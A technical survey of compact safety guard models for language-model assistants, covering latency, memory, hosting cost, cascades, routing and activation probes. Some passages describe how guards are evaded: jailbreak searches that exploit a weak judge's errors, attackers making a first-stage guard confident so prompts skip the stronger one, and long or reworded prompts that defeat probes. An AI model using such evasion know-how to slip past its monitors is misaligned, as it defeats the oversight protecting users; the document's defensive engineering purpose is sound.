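*DynaGuard* (2025) tested this ability with instructions from IFEval, a benchmark of how well models follow directions. Its guard treated each instruction as a new policy and explained any violation to Ministral-8B, which then tried again. This raised Ministral's score from 57.3% to 63.8%. The paper also reports how much its training method improves F1, but it averages the gain over models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show whether small models follow new policies less well than large ones.

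*UbuntuGuard*, which gives guards a written policy, roughly compares model families. In English, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 98.6 and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard scored 97.3. Two fixed-label guards with 8 billion parameters, Llama Guard 3 and NemoGuard, did much worse, which was probably inevitable because their training fixed the policy in advance. The result shows that being able to use a written policy can matter more than size above 8 billion parameters, but it is not evidence about models with fewer than a billion.

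A guard that can read a policy may still apply it inconsistently. In work with refugees and asylum seekers, Pakzad (2026) found in *From Evaluation to Guardrails* that guards gave different scores under identical policies in English and Farsi. Some rules also required facts that the text did not contain, such as whether a charity exists or a law is still in force. Pakzad's team gave a guard access to web search, and 35 participants compared it with a version without search. The two versions agreed on 90% of verdicts. In one case where they disagreed, the search exposed a factual error that the text-only version had missed.

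## Latency, memory and running cost

A compact guard is faster and cheaper to run than a guard with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but by less than the difference in size suggests. In two published comparisons, a compact guard with about a thirteenth of a larger guard's parameters cost about a third as much to run, and one with about an eighteenth cost about a quarter as much. Speed often depends more on the number of tokens a guard generates than on its parameter count.

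### Where the time goes

An application that sends a prompt to a decoder guard waits for

$$T = T_{\text{network}} + T_{\text{queue}} + T_{\text{read}} + (n-1)\,T_{\text{token}}$$

The network time covers the trip to the guard's server and back, and the queue time is the wait while the server handles earlier prompts. The guard then processes the prompt in one forward pass, which also produces the first token of the verdict. A verdict of *n* tokens needs *n* − 1 more passes, one for each remaining token. An encoder guard scores its labels in the first pass, so it needs no more.

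Engineers who run language models measure similar quantities. In a talk reported by InfoQ (2026), Legare Kerrison and Cedric Clyburn of Red Hat stressed three: requests per second, time to first token (the first three terms of the formula) and inter-token latency (the time for each further token). A guard such as Llama Guard gives its verdict in the first token, so an application that needs only "safe" or "unsafe" can stop there.

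A common rule of thumb is that a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 4.1 trillion operations to read a 256-token prompt. Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor (GPU) common in data centers, can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so reading the prompt takes at least 13 milliseconds (ms). Writing one more token needs only 16 billion operations, but the GPU first has to fetch all 16 GB of weights from its memory at about 2 TB a second. This takes about 8 ms per token, so writing two tokens can take longer than reading the whole prompt.

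By the same rule, a guard with 0.3 billion parameters could process the prompt in half a millisecond. No guard gets close to that, because the software also has to split the text into tokens and start hundreds of small operations on the GPU. This overhead hardly shrinks with the model, which is one reason small guards save less time than would be expected from their parameter counts. The rule also leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which becomes important for very long inputs.

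### Short verdicts and long ones

Zaratiana and colleagues timed GLiGuard against three decoder guards on one A100. The first three numeric columns show the median latency for one prompt of the stated length. The last two show throughput in 256-token prompts per second, processed one at a time and in batches of 16.

| Guard | Output | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | Singly | Batches of 16 |
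|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard, 0.3 billion | Label scores | 26 ms | 32 ms | 73 ms | 34 | 253 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | Structured text | 421 ms | 428 ms | 454 ms | 2.35 | 2.33 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | Structured text | 426 ms | 428 ms | 486 ms | 2.5 | 19 |
| ShieldGemma, 27 billion | One token | 85 ms | 138 ms | 314 ms | 11.3 | 19.6 |

On short prompts, GLiGuard is 16 times as fast as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. ShieldGemma has more than three times as many parameters as Qwen3Guard but is five times as fast, because it outputs a single "Yes" or "No". GLiGuard is only about three times as fast as ShieldGemma on these prompts, although it has a ninetieth of the parameters.

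Halving Qwen3Guard's size barely changed its latency. The bottleneck is more likely to be software overhead than fetching weights, since both versions have 36 layers and so start a similar number of operations for every token. If fetching weights were the bottleneck, the 4-billion-parameter version would generate each token in about half the time. Making the prompt 16 times as long added only 60 ms to the larger version's 426 ms, so most of its time went on generating the verdict. ShieldGemma's latency nearly quadrupled over the same range, as expected for a very large model that does little besides process the prompt.

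The test procedure favors GLiGuard. Zaratiana and colleagues, who work for GLiGuard's maker, Fastino Labs, ran the decoders with a general-purpose function from the Hugging Face Transformers library. Companies usually serve such models with dedicated software, such as vLLM, which spends less time between tokens. Qwen3Guard would probably run considerably faster with such software, and GLiGuard would gain less because it doesn't generate tokens.

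Some of the throughput figures also look wrong. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard handled about 2.3 prompts per second at every batch size, exactly the rate it would reach processing them one at a time, so the batching may not have worked. ShieldGemma's rate of 11.3 prompts per second implies 88 ms per prompt, but the latency test gives 138 ms for prompts of the same length. GLiGuard's own figures are consistent with each other, so its absolute speed is easier to trust than the claim that it is 16 times as fast as its rivals.

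### The price of written reasoning

Reasoning guards generate hundreds of tokens, and their latency grows with the token count. Sai and colleagues timed several guards on one H100, a newer GPU than the A100.

| Guard | Tokens per query | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 3.7 | 111 ms |
| CoLaGuard, 3 billion | 13.0 | 319 ms |
| CoLaGuard, 8 billion | 12.9 | 342 ms |
| GuardReasoner, 3 billion | 282 | 3,801 ms |
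| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | 289 | 4,408 ms |

Replacing the larger GuardReasoner with the smaller one would save 14% of the time. Llama Guard 3, which has the same 8 billion parameters as the larger GuardReasoner, takes 97% less time but is much less accurate in this comparison. That does not prove that written reasoning is worth four seconds, since LeanGuard's developers found that a 1-billion-parameter model did equally well when trained on the verdicts alone.

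CoLaGuard's headline speedup of 12.9 times is relative to GuardReasoner, and it is three times slower than Llama Guard 3. A developer choosing a compact guard can't assume that a smaller model will be faster, because the table shows that a 3-billion-parameter model can be 34 times slower than one with 8 billion.

### Memory

The weights occupy the number of parameters times the number of bits per parameter, divided by eight to give bytes:

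| Precision | 0.4 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.8 GB | 14 GB |
| 8 bits | 0.4 GB | 7 GB |
| 4 bits | 0.2 GB | 3.5 GB |

A running guard needs more memory than this because it stores intermediate results for every prompt in progress. A decoder also keeps a cache of earlier tokens to avoid reprocessing them for each new one. For a model built like the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the cache takes about 0.13 GB per 1,000 tokens, or 2 GB for a batch of 16 prompts of 1,000 tokens each.

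In the HarmAug study, Lee and colleagues measured peak memory of 3.4 GB for their 435-million-parameter DeBERTa guard, 22.6 GB for WildGuard and 28.8 GB for Llama Guard 3. The DeBERTa guard has 5% of Llama Guard 3's parameters but used 12% of its memory. At those settings, Llama Guard 3 would not fit on a GPU with 24 GB, while the DeBERTa guard could share one with a small assistant model.

Quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits, also speeds up text generation because the GPU reads less data for each token. The model can lose some accuracy, as Prem found with MiniGuard on production traffic.

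### Slow requests, queues and batches

A median latency of 35 ms means that half of all requests finish within 35 ms, but it doesn't measure how slow the rest are. The 95th-percentile latency (P95) is the time within which 95% of requests finish, and P99 is the time within which 99% finish. Prem reports a P95 of 67 ms for MiniGuard and 165 ms for Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter Nemotron guard, with one request at a time. MiniGuard's advantage grows from about 2.5 times to between four and five times on the L40S, an older and cheaper GPU.

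Slow requests matter more when one task needs many checks. If an AI agent waits for the guard 20 times during a task and the delays are independent, the chance that at least one check exceeds the P95 latency is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Queues are a common cause of slow requests. Suppose that prompts arrive at random, and that a server takes a fixed time *S* for each and handles them one by one. If the server is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait before it starts on a new prompt is

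$$T_{\text{queue}} = \frac{\rho}{2(1-\rho)}\,S$$

At two prompts per second, a guard that takes 426 ms per prompt is busy 85% of the time, and each prompt waits an average of 1.2 seconds before processing starts. A guard that takes 26 ms is busy 5% of the time, and the average wait is under a millisecond. The second guard is 16 times as fast in an idle test, but about 60 times as fast under this modest load when waiting time is included.

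Batching reduces queueing because the GPU fetches each weight once and uses it for every prompt in the batch, so throughput rises much faster than latency. GLiGuard takes about 29 ms for a single prompt and 63 ms for a batch of 16, which means that batching roughly doubles the latency of each prompt but increases throughput more than sevenfold.

Most published latency figures exclude time spent waiting in a queue. Artificial Analysis sent each guard 450 prompts, one at a time, after discarding 20 warm-up requests. For the guards it hosted, it measured latency on the server, with no network delay, but it timed OpenAI's moderation service over the internet. These conditions are sensible for comparing the hosted guards with each other. An operator still needs to test at the request rate expected in the busiest hour.

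### Running the guard alongside the assistant

An application does not have to wait for the guard before it sends the prompt to the assistant. It can send the prompt to both at once and hold back the assistant's answer until the verdict arrives. The user then notices only

$$\text{added delay} = \max(0,\; T_{\text{guard}} - T_{\text{assistant}})$$

where *T*assistant is the assistant's time to first token. If the assistant needs 500 ms, a guard that takes 111 ms adds no delay and neither does one that takes 26 ms, so the user gains nothing from the faster one. The larger GuardReasoner would add almost four seconds.

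This arrangement wastes computation, because the assistant starts work on prompts that the guard then blocks. Artificial Analysis notes that blocking a prompt early saves the expense of running the main system. The waste is small when few prompts are harmful and the false positive rate (FPR) is low.

An application cannot hide the delay from a guardrail check when an agent is about to send an email or delete a file. It has to wait for the verdict because it may be unable to undo the action. Delays from checks on the assistant's answer are also harder to hide, because the application may have to hold back text that the assistant has already written. In these cases, a compact guard's speed directly affects how long the user waits.

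### What a million prompts cost

An operator who rents a GPU pays for it by the hour, so the cost of a million prompts is

$$\text{cost per million} = \frac{\text{hourly price} \times 10^6}{3{,}600 \times \text{prompts per second}}$$

At an illustrative rate of $2 an hour, classifying a million prompts costs $2.20 with GLiGuard, which processes 253 prompts per second, and $29 with Qwen3Guard, which processes 19. Without batching, the costs rise to $16 and $222. Because batching reduces the cost of each model by a factor of more than seven, a quoted price is hard to interpret without knowing the load it assumes.

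Two teams have published actual prices. Prem, which makes MiniGuard, reports $15.54 per million requests for MiniGuard and $46.93 for the Nemotron guard, but does not state the GPU's hourly price or the load. Lee and colleagues rented an A100 and paid $0.022 for one pass over the WildGuardMix test set with their DeBERTa guard, $0.083 with Llama Guard 3 and $0.180 with WildGuard. The prices per million below use Artificial Analysis's count of about 1,725 items in that set.

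| Guard | Parameters | Cost per million | Cost of 100 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGuard | 0.6 billion | $15.54 | $1,554 |
| Nemotron guard | 8 billion | $46.93 | $4,693 |
| DeBERTa with HarmAug | 0.4 billion | about $13 | about $1,300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | about $48 | about $4,800 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | about $104 | about $10,400 |

The two sources agree surprisingly well, but this is partly luck because their hardware and inputs differ. WildGuard costs twice as much to run as Llama Guard 3 despite having fewer parameters, probably because it generates three lines of output for each item.

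Lee and colleagues also state that their guard needs only 0.6% as many operations per token as Llama Guard 3, which seems to overstate the saving. Their figure for Llama Guard 3, 124 billion operations, is about eight times what the rule of two operations per parameter gives. Under that rule, the share would be about 5%. The measured figure of 26% of the cost is a better guide to actual spending.

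### A monthly bill, with mistakes included

At Prem's prices, an operator with 100 million prompts a month would save about $3,100 a month by choosing MiniGuard over the Nemotron guard. These prices depend on the GPUs staying reasonably busy. That volume averages 39 prompts per second, and perhaps three times that in the busiest hour. At $2 per GPU-hour, one GPU running GLiGuard at the published rate could handle the peak for $1,440 a month. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard would need seven GPUs, for about $10,000 a month, though Qwen3Guard would need fewer with better serving software.

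At a million prompts a month, either guard needs only one GPU, which sits idle most of the time. Each guard then costs $1,440, and the smaller one saves money only if the operator runs it on a cheaper GPU, an ordinary processor, or a machine the company already rents.

The hosting bill leaves out the guard's mistakes. Let *c* be the cost of checking one prompt, *v* the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless one and *m* the cost of missing a harmful one. If 1% of the 100 million prompts are harmful, the monthly total is

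$$100{,}000{,}000\,c + 99{,}000{,}000\,f v + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-r)\,m$$

where *f* is the FPR and *r* is recall. The next table shows how many extra false alarms would cancel the $3,139 difference between Prem's two guards, if their recall were the same.

| Cost of one wrongly blocked prompt | Extra blocked prompts per month | Increase in FPR |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 313,900 | 0.32 points |
| $0.10 | 31,390 | 0.03 points |
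| $1.00 | 3,139 | 0.003 points |

Ten cents is a plausible cost for a wrongly blocked prompt: it assumes that one in a thousand leads a customer to cancel a $20-a-month subscription five months early. At that cost, the guard that is cheaper to run would cost more overall if its FPR were 0.03 percentage points higher. Public test sets are too small to detect such a difference, so an operator cannot tell from published scores which guard is cheaper overall.

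Larger differences occur. On Meta's internal English test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had an FPR of 4.0%, compared with 8.4% for the compressed 1-billion-parameter version that Fedorov and colleagues built for phones. If the same gap held on live traffic, the smaller model would wrongly block about 4.4 million more prompts a month, which would cost $436,000 with *v* at ten cents. The gap on ordinary messages is probably much smaller, but it would have to be more than a hundred times smaller for the hosting savings to cover the cost of the extra wrong blocks.

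The calculation can also favor the small guard. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter student whose FPR was one point below that of its 8-billion-parameter teacher. The two models' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference may not be real. If it is, the student would reduce the cost of wrongly blocked prompts by $99,000 a month, many times what it saves in hosting.

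Missed harmful prompts can also offset the savings from using a smaller model. In the test by Waibl and colleagues, the smallest Qwen3Guard's recall was 2.2 points lower than the largest one's. At a million harmful prompts a month, the smallest model would miss 22,000 more, which would cancel a saving of $3,139 if each miss cost about 14 cents. The actual cost depends on how many of those prompts the assistant would have refused anyway.

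Hosting cost is therefore a weak reason for a large service to pick one guard over another. It matters more to an operator who runs several checks on every step of an agent's work, or whose users lose little when the guard wrongly blocks them. An operator can also keep part of the savings from a smaller guard by sending only some prompts to the larger one.

### Airbnb's comparison with hosted models

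Some companies rent a large general model by the token instead of running a guard. *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, by Gibson and Elmalaha, compares the two approaches on a task at Airbnb, where a classifier checks content for violations of the company's policy on pricing and payment transparency before that content goes online. The classifier has to return a score within 200 ms, thousands of times a minute. It doesn't detect harmful prompts, but it works under conditions much like a guard's, and its false positives also block legitimate content.

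Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of Airbnb's own examples raised the F1 of Gemma4-E2B, a model with 2 billion effective parameters, from 0.563 to 0.902 on 10,000 test examples. That was about level with the best hosted models. On a single GPU, its median latency was 35 ms and its P99 was about 85 ms. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had medians of about 900 ms and P99s of several seconds, even with little reasoning.

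A more detailed prompt, with 2,700 words of instructions instead of about 400, raised the hosted generative models' scores by one to three points and the frontier models' cost by 20% to 40%. The models fast enough to meet the latency limit improved modestly, and a large gap remained.

At Airbnb's volume of a hundred million prompts a month, or about 2,300 a minute, the hosted frontier models cost about a hundred times as much as the single GPU. They were cheaper only below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute, or about 650,000 to 1.3 million a month. The comparison uses list prices from October 2026 and assumes generous discounts for repeated text, which favors the hosted models. It leaves out the cost of labelling the training data and of the engineers' time, which favors Airbnb's classifier, especially at low volume.

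The accuracy comparison also slightly favors the classifier. Gibson and Elmalaha report the best F1 over all thresholds for models that return scores, but most hosted models return only a verdict, so they have just one F1 to report. With the short prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96. Airbnb wanted fewer false positives and could get them from that model only by rewriting the prompt.

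Jev, a hosted model from TypeSafe, avoids this problem because it returns a probability. It was the most accurate model under 100 ms that Airbnb had not trained itself, but it cost nearly five times as much as the GPU. Its cost quadrupled with the detailed prompt because its price includes no discount for repeated text. Red Hat's *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares Jev as a guard with the company's own guardrails on safety, cost and latency.

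### Guards on phones

Phones have the tightest memory limits. The phones Lee and colleagues had in mind, such as the iPhone 15 and Pixel 8 Pro, have 6 to 12 GB of working memory, and an app can usually use only a small part of it. A guard with 7 billion parameters does not fit, even at 8 bits per parameter.

Fedorov and colleagues describe how Meta shrank the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 from 2.8 GB to 440 MB. They first removed 4 of the model's 16 layers, choosing those that changed their input least, and narrowed the rest, which reduced the size to 2.1 GB. They then rounded the weights of the main layers to 4-bit values, with one scaling factor for each group of 256 weights, and continued training with the rounding in place so that the model could adapt. This reduced the size to 0.9 GB. Rounding the embeddings to 4 bits as well, without further training, reduced it to 0.5 GB.

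Because the guard outputs only 20 different tokens, Meta's last step was to delete the output layer's weights for all other tokens, which saved another 131 MB. Meta also trained the guard on the 8-billion-parameter version's outputs, which raised its F1 by 1.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

On a Motorola Razr phone, the guard produced its first token within 2.5 seconds and at least 30 tokens a second after that. Meta took these measurements itself, using the phone's main processor without its AI accelerator. Each later token took at most about 33 ms, so nearly all of the delay came from reading the input, unlike with Qwen3Guard on a data-center GPU, where the pattern was reversed. Shortening the policy text would therefore reduce the delay on the phone more than shortening the verdict. A 2.5-second wait would still be noticeable if the phone's assistant could start answering sooner.

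An on-device guard also works without a connection and has no network delay. If the assistant runs on the device too, the prompt never leaves it. If the assistant runs on a server, only blocked prompts stay private, because the operator receives every prompt the guard allows. A company that runs a guard on its own servers gets a smaller privacy benefit, which is that it does not have to send users' messages to another firm for checking.

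Operators have less control over a guard that runs on the user's device. A user who can modify the app may be able to remove the guard, and the operator has to ship an update to every phone when the policy changes. An on-device guard is better suited to protecting users from content they do not want than to stopping a determined attacker.

### Retraining and testing

A guard's running cost includes keeping it up to date. In the HarmAug study, retraining the small guard for coded attacks took half as long as retraining its teacher. The small guard has an eighteenth of the parameters, so the two-operations rule would suggest a much bigger saving. The run was only 200 steps with batches of eight, so fixed overheads may have taken up much of the time, and the gap could be wider in a longer run.

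Developers also use guards to search for prompts that make an assistant misbehave. A program writes candidate prompts, the assistant answers them, and a guard scores the answers so that the program learns which prompts succeed. Lee and colleagues' search took 17 hours and 23 minutes with Llama Guard 3 as the judge and 9 hours and 8 minutes with their compact guard. When they had Llama Guard 3 score the prompts from both searches, those found with the compact guard averaged 0.82 out of 1, compared with 0.99 for those found with Llama Guard 3. The prompts found with the compact guard were more varied.

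The search took 8 hours and 32 minutes with HateBERT, an older and smaller classifier for hateful text. HateBERT gave the program's prompts high scores during the search, but Llama Guard 3 scored them at zero. The program had learned to exploit HateBERT's mistakes, so the shorter running time was no benefit.

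## Using a small guard first and a larger one for hard prompts

An operator can keep most of a small guard's savings by running it on every prompt and a larger guard on only a few percent of them. The simplest method is to send the larger guard everything the small one flags. A more ambitious method is to train a router to predict which prompts the small guard will get wrong. Operators who run the assistant themselves can make the first check even cheaper by reading the assistant's internal computations instead of running a separate guard.

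### Passing on every flagged prompt

In this arrangement, known as a cascade, the application blocks a prompt only if both guards flag it. Suppose that 1% of a million prompts are harmful. The small guard has a recall of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05, and the larger guard has a recall of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.02. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Guard | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Recall | Precision |
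|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small guard alone | 9,500 | 49,500 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Larger guard alone | 9,000 | 19,800 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Small guard, then larger guard | 8,550 | 990 | 0.855 | 0.90 |

The larger guard classifies 59,000 prompts, or 5.9% of the traffic. About 16% of these are harmful, compared with 1% of all prompts, so its precision is much higher than it would be on ordinary traffic.

Recall is lower than with either guard alone, because the cascade misses a harmful prompt if either guard misses it. The 500 harmful prompts that the small guard passes never reach the larger guard, so even a perfect second guard could not raise recall above 0.95. An operator can raise this limit by lowering the small guard's threshold, since a false alarm at the first stage only adds some computation. If the small guard's recall rose to 0.99 and its FPR to 0.15, the cascade would catch 89% of harmful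 prompts, but it would send 15.8% of traffic to the larger guard and precision would fall to 0.75.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's classifiers that check both prompts and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic chose a low threshold for the first stage, which flags the vast majority of known attacks and sends about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

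The cap is a bigger problem when people are trying to evade the guards. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that if an attacker can make the weaker model confident that a prompt is harmless, the prompt never reaches the stronger one.

### Overlapping errors

Two guards rarely make independent errors. They often learn from similar data and react to the same words, so both may flag a harmless question about killing a Python process. In the example, the larger guard would flag 19,800 harmless prompts if it received all the traffic. If the small guard flags all of these too, the cascade's precision is about 0.3, no better than the larger guard alone. If the larger guard flags 10% of the harmless prompts it receives from the small guard, instead of 2%, precision is 0.63.

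Overlapping misses are less of a problem. If the larger guard would also have missed the 500 prompts that the small guard missed, the cascade's recall is 0.90 instead of 0.855. The precision figure of 0.90 is therefore less reliable than the recall figure. To estimate precision properly, an operator has to measure the larger guard's FPR on harmless prompts that the small guard flags.

Guards that work in different ways may share fewer failures. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that two separate guards ranked attempted jailbreaks more similarly than a guard and a classifier that reads the assistant's internals did. However, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that safeguards built around one assistant all depend on that assistant's behavior, which could make them fail together even if they work in different ways.

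### Average cost and the slowest prompts

If the application sends a share *s* of prompts to the larger guard, the average cost per prompt is

$$c_{\text{average}} = c_{\text{small}} + s \, c_{\text{large}}$$

At Prem's prices for MiniGuard and the Nemotron guard, with *s* at 5.9%, a million prompts cost $15.54 + 0.059 × $46.93 = $18.31. That is 39% of the cost of running the larger guard on every prompt. The small guard accounts for 85% of the $18.31, so sending fewer prompts to the larger guard would save little more.

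Anthropic's cascade followed the same pattern. Its first stage cost about a third as much as its second, and it escalated 10% of traffic. By the formula, the first stage accounts for 77% of the total cost, which matches the published figure. The system cost 5.4 times less than Anthropic's earlier single classifier. A newer model and more efficient software account for a factor of three, and the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about two.

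The formula also gives the average latency, but escalated prompts take longer than the average. Suppose the small guard takes 30 ms and the larger one 110 ms. The average is then about 36 ms, but 5.9% of prompts wait 140 ms for both verdicts. Because this is more than 5% of prompts, the 95th-percentile latency is 140 ms, compared with 110 ms for the larger guard alone.

Sending hard prompts to a larger guard is worthwhile only if it corrects some of the small guard's mistakes. *UniGuard* found only marginal improvements when it increased the size of its guard from 0.6 billion to 4 and 8 billion parameters. Two guards with similar scores can still complement each other if they fail on different prompts.

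### SafeRoute

A cascade that sends only flagged prompts to the larger guard can correct the small guard's false alarms but not its misses. SafeRoute can correct both because its router runs on every prompt. Lee and colleagues built it around the two sizes of Llama Guard 3 and first measured how much a perfect choice between them would gain. They used 1,689 prompt-response pairs, 282 of them harmful, from the WildGuardMix test set.

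| System | F1 | Share of cases using the 8-billion-parameter guard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 0.670 | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 0.705 | 100% |
| Perfect selector | 0.810 | 5.09% |

The perfect selector uses the larger guard only in the 86 cases where the larger guard is right and the smaller one is wrong. It scores far above the larger guard alone because it also keeps the smaller guard's correct verdicts when the larger one is wrong. No real system can match it, since this selection requires the correct answers in advance.

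Lee and colleagues trained a router to approximate this choice. They ran both guards on WildGuardMix's training data and labelled an item 1 if only the larger guard was right, and 0 otherwise. Items that both guards got wrong were labelled 0 because the larger guard would not help. Few items were labelled 1, so the researchers had a general language model write seven paraphrases of each item, labelled the paraphrases in the same way, and balanced the two labels in each training batch.

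The router is a three-layer network. Its input is the output of the small guard's last layer at the last token, which the guard also uses to compute its verdict. Because the guard has already produced this output, the router adds little computation. The output also seems to contain information about the guard's weaknesses that the text alone does not. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with the output of ModernBERT, a separate encoder, the router severely overfitted its training data.

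The main alternative is to pass on the prompts about which the small guard is uncertain. If *q* is its probability of "unsafe", the usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy

$$H = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

which is 1 when *q* is 0.5 and 0 when the guard is certain. The rule in this study uses the larger guard when *H* exceeds 0.5, meaning that *q* is between about 0.11 and 0.89. The next table shows how well each method finds the cases that only the larger guard gets right, measured by F1.

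| Test set | Router | Uncertainty rule |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, with responses | 0.543 | 0.295 |
| WildGuardMix, prompts only | 0.505 | 0.311 |
| ToxicChat | 0.568 | 0.400 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.350 | 0.417 |
| XSTest | 0.499 | 0.247 |
| HarmBench | 0.512 | 0.409 |
| Average | 0.496 | 0.347 |

The router scores 0.543 on WildGuardMix, well above the roughly 0.10 from sending everything to the larger guard, but it still makes many mistakes. If it picked exactly 86 cases to send, about 47 would be the right ones.

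Lee and colleagues also measured latency on an H200 processor. With the router, the combined system's F1 was well above the small guard's and about the same as the larger guard's. The router added less delay than any of the uncertainty rules because it sent fewer cases to the larger guard needlessly. It still missed most of the possible gain in F1, up to 0.810.

With IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian as the larger model, the router gave the best balance of speed and accuracy on four of the six test sets. On OpenAI Moderation and HarmBench, it was faster than the uncertainty rules, but some of those rules improved F1 slightly more.

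### Why confident mistakes defeat an uncertainty rule

Suppose the small guard gives the harmless answer about the "Hitman" game a 0.98 probability of being unsafe. The entropy is only 0.14, so the uncertainty rule keeps the wrong verdict. Such cases are common because guards tend to be overconfident. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) identifies confident mistakes as a weakness of safety cascades. It tests a three-stage cascade that starts with simple classifiers on ordinary processors and ends with a compact model on a GPU.

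The rule also wastes computation on prompts that are hard for both guards. A request may be so ambiguous that the larger guard does no better than the small one, and the small guard's probability can't be used to identify such requests, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

In the SafeRoute experiments, calibration by temperature scaling made the uncertainty rule worse, cutting its average F1 from 0.347 to 0.166. Temperature scaling does not change which prompts the guard is least certain about, so the drop must come from keeping the entropy cutoff at 0.5. Softer scores probably pushed many more prompts past that cutoff. Choosing a separate cutoff for each rule would have been a fairer test and might have narrowed the router's lead.

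Lee and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a routing rule can lose through wrong choices:

$$R_{\text{rule}} \le R_{\text{perfect}} + M\sqrt{P(\text{wrong choice})}$$

*R* is the average cross-entropy loss, and *M* is the root-mean-square difference between the two guards' losses. Reducing wrong choices to a quarter halves the largest possible gap. The bound applies to any rule, including one based on uncertainty, but a trained router has the advantage that more and better examples can reduce its wrong choices.

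The router still has no direct information about the larger guard. Adding that guard's internal numbers to the input improved accuracy but made the system slower than the larger guard alone. The weak result on OpenAI Moderation suggests that the training data also matter. Because the labels depend on both guards, an operator who replaces either one has to relabel the data and retrain the router.

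### Reading the assistant's own activations

Since the first stage accounts for most of a cascade's cost, the largest remaining saving comes from making it cheaper. As an assistant reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. A linear probe is a very small classifier that turns activations *h* into a probability of harm:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

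Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the function σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The assistant computes *h* with or without the probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter assistant needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter guard needs about 8 billion.

Anthropic's 2025 study compared several such methods with separate guards of different sizes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained them all on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. They averaged recall over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, giving more weight to the lower rates. The costs below are illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' designs confidential.

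| Method | Added computation, relative to the assistant | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| One retrained layer | About 4% | Slightly better than a separate guard that adds about 25% |
| Probe, highest moving average over tokens | About 0.1% | Similar to a separate guard that adds 2% |
| Probe, average over all tokens | About 0.1% | Worse than a separate guard that adds 0.6% |

For the first method, the researchers retrained a copy of the assistant's last layer to judge prompts and left the rest of the model unchanged. Retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear improvement. The plain average did badly because a short harmful passage barely affects the average over a long prompt.

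The retrained layer and the moving-average probe each cut costs more than tenfold when used as the first stage of a cascade, without a significant loss of detection. The test attacks came from people who were targeting other models and did not know about these methods, so the results could be worse against someone trying to fool the probe.

The later Anthropic system uses a probe as its first stage. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the final score combines both models' logits. Over a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries and cost about a fortieth as much as running the earlier single classifier on everything. The probe was more likely than the separate classifiers to flag harmless scientific questions, which is a good reason not to let it block prompts by itself.

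Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade uses the probe's verdict when the score is very low or very high, and sends the other inputs to a language model. When it sent 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. It could still beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

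A simple averaging probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of the attacks placed in very long prompts. A redesigned probe, trained on the same short prompts but using the highest-scoring short stretch of text instead of an average, missed 3%.

### Speed and accuracy of probes

For small models, Llorente-Saguer found that the probe added about 4 ms when it shared the assistant's forward pass and took 26 ms when it ran its own. WildGuard took 50 ms and Llama Guard 3 took 74 ms, both on a faster GPU. However, the probe was less accurate, with an average recall of 0.797 at a 1% FPR, while both guards exceeded 0.93.

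A probe can score higher when its training data resemble the test data. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a 12.6-million-parameter probe on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using the training portion of Aegis 2.0. The probe ran in under a millisecond and had an F1 of 83.5 on Aegis 2.0, ahead of WildGuard at 81.9 and Llama Guard 3 at 77.3.

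Unfamiliar wording exposes the weakness of these methods. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested probes on 15 assistants. On held-out prompts from familiar sources, the probes were nearly perfect. On reworded prompts, at the same false alarm rate as the assistants' own refusals, the typical results were:

| Method | Harmful prompts caught |
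|---|---|
| Linear probe, read at the end of the user's prompt | 31.5% |
| Assistant's own refusals | 32.1% |
| Classifier using only a sentence embedding of the text | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 39.5% |
| Activation classifier, read just before the reply | 43.9% |

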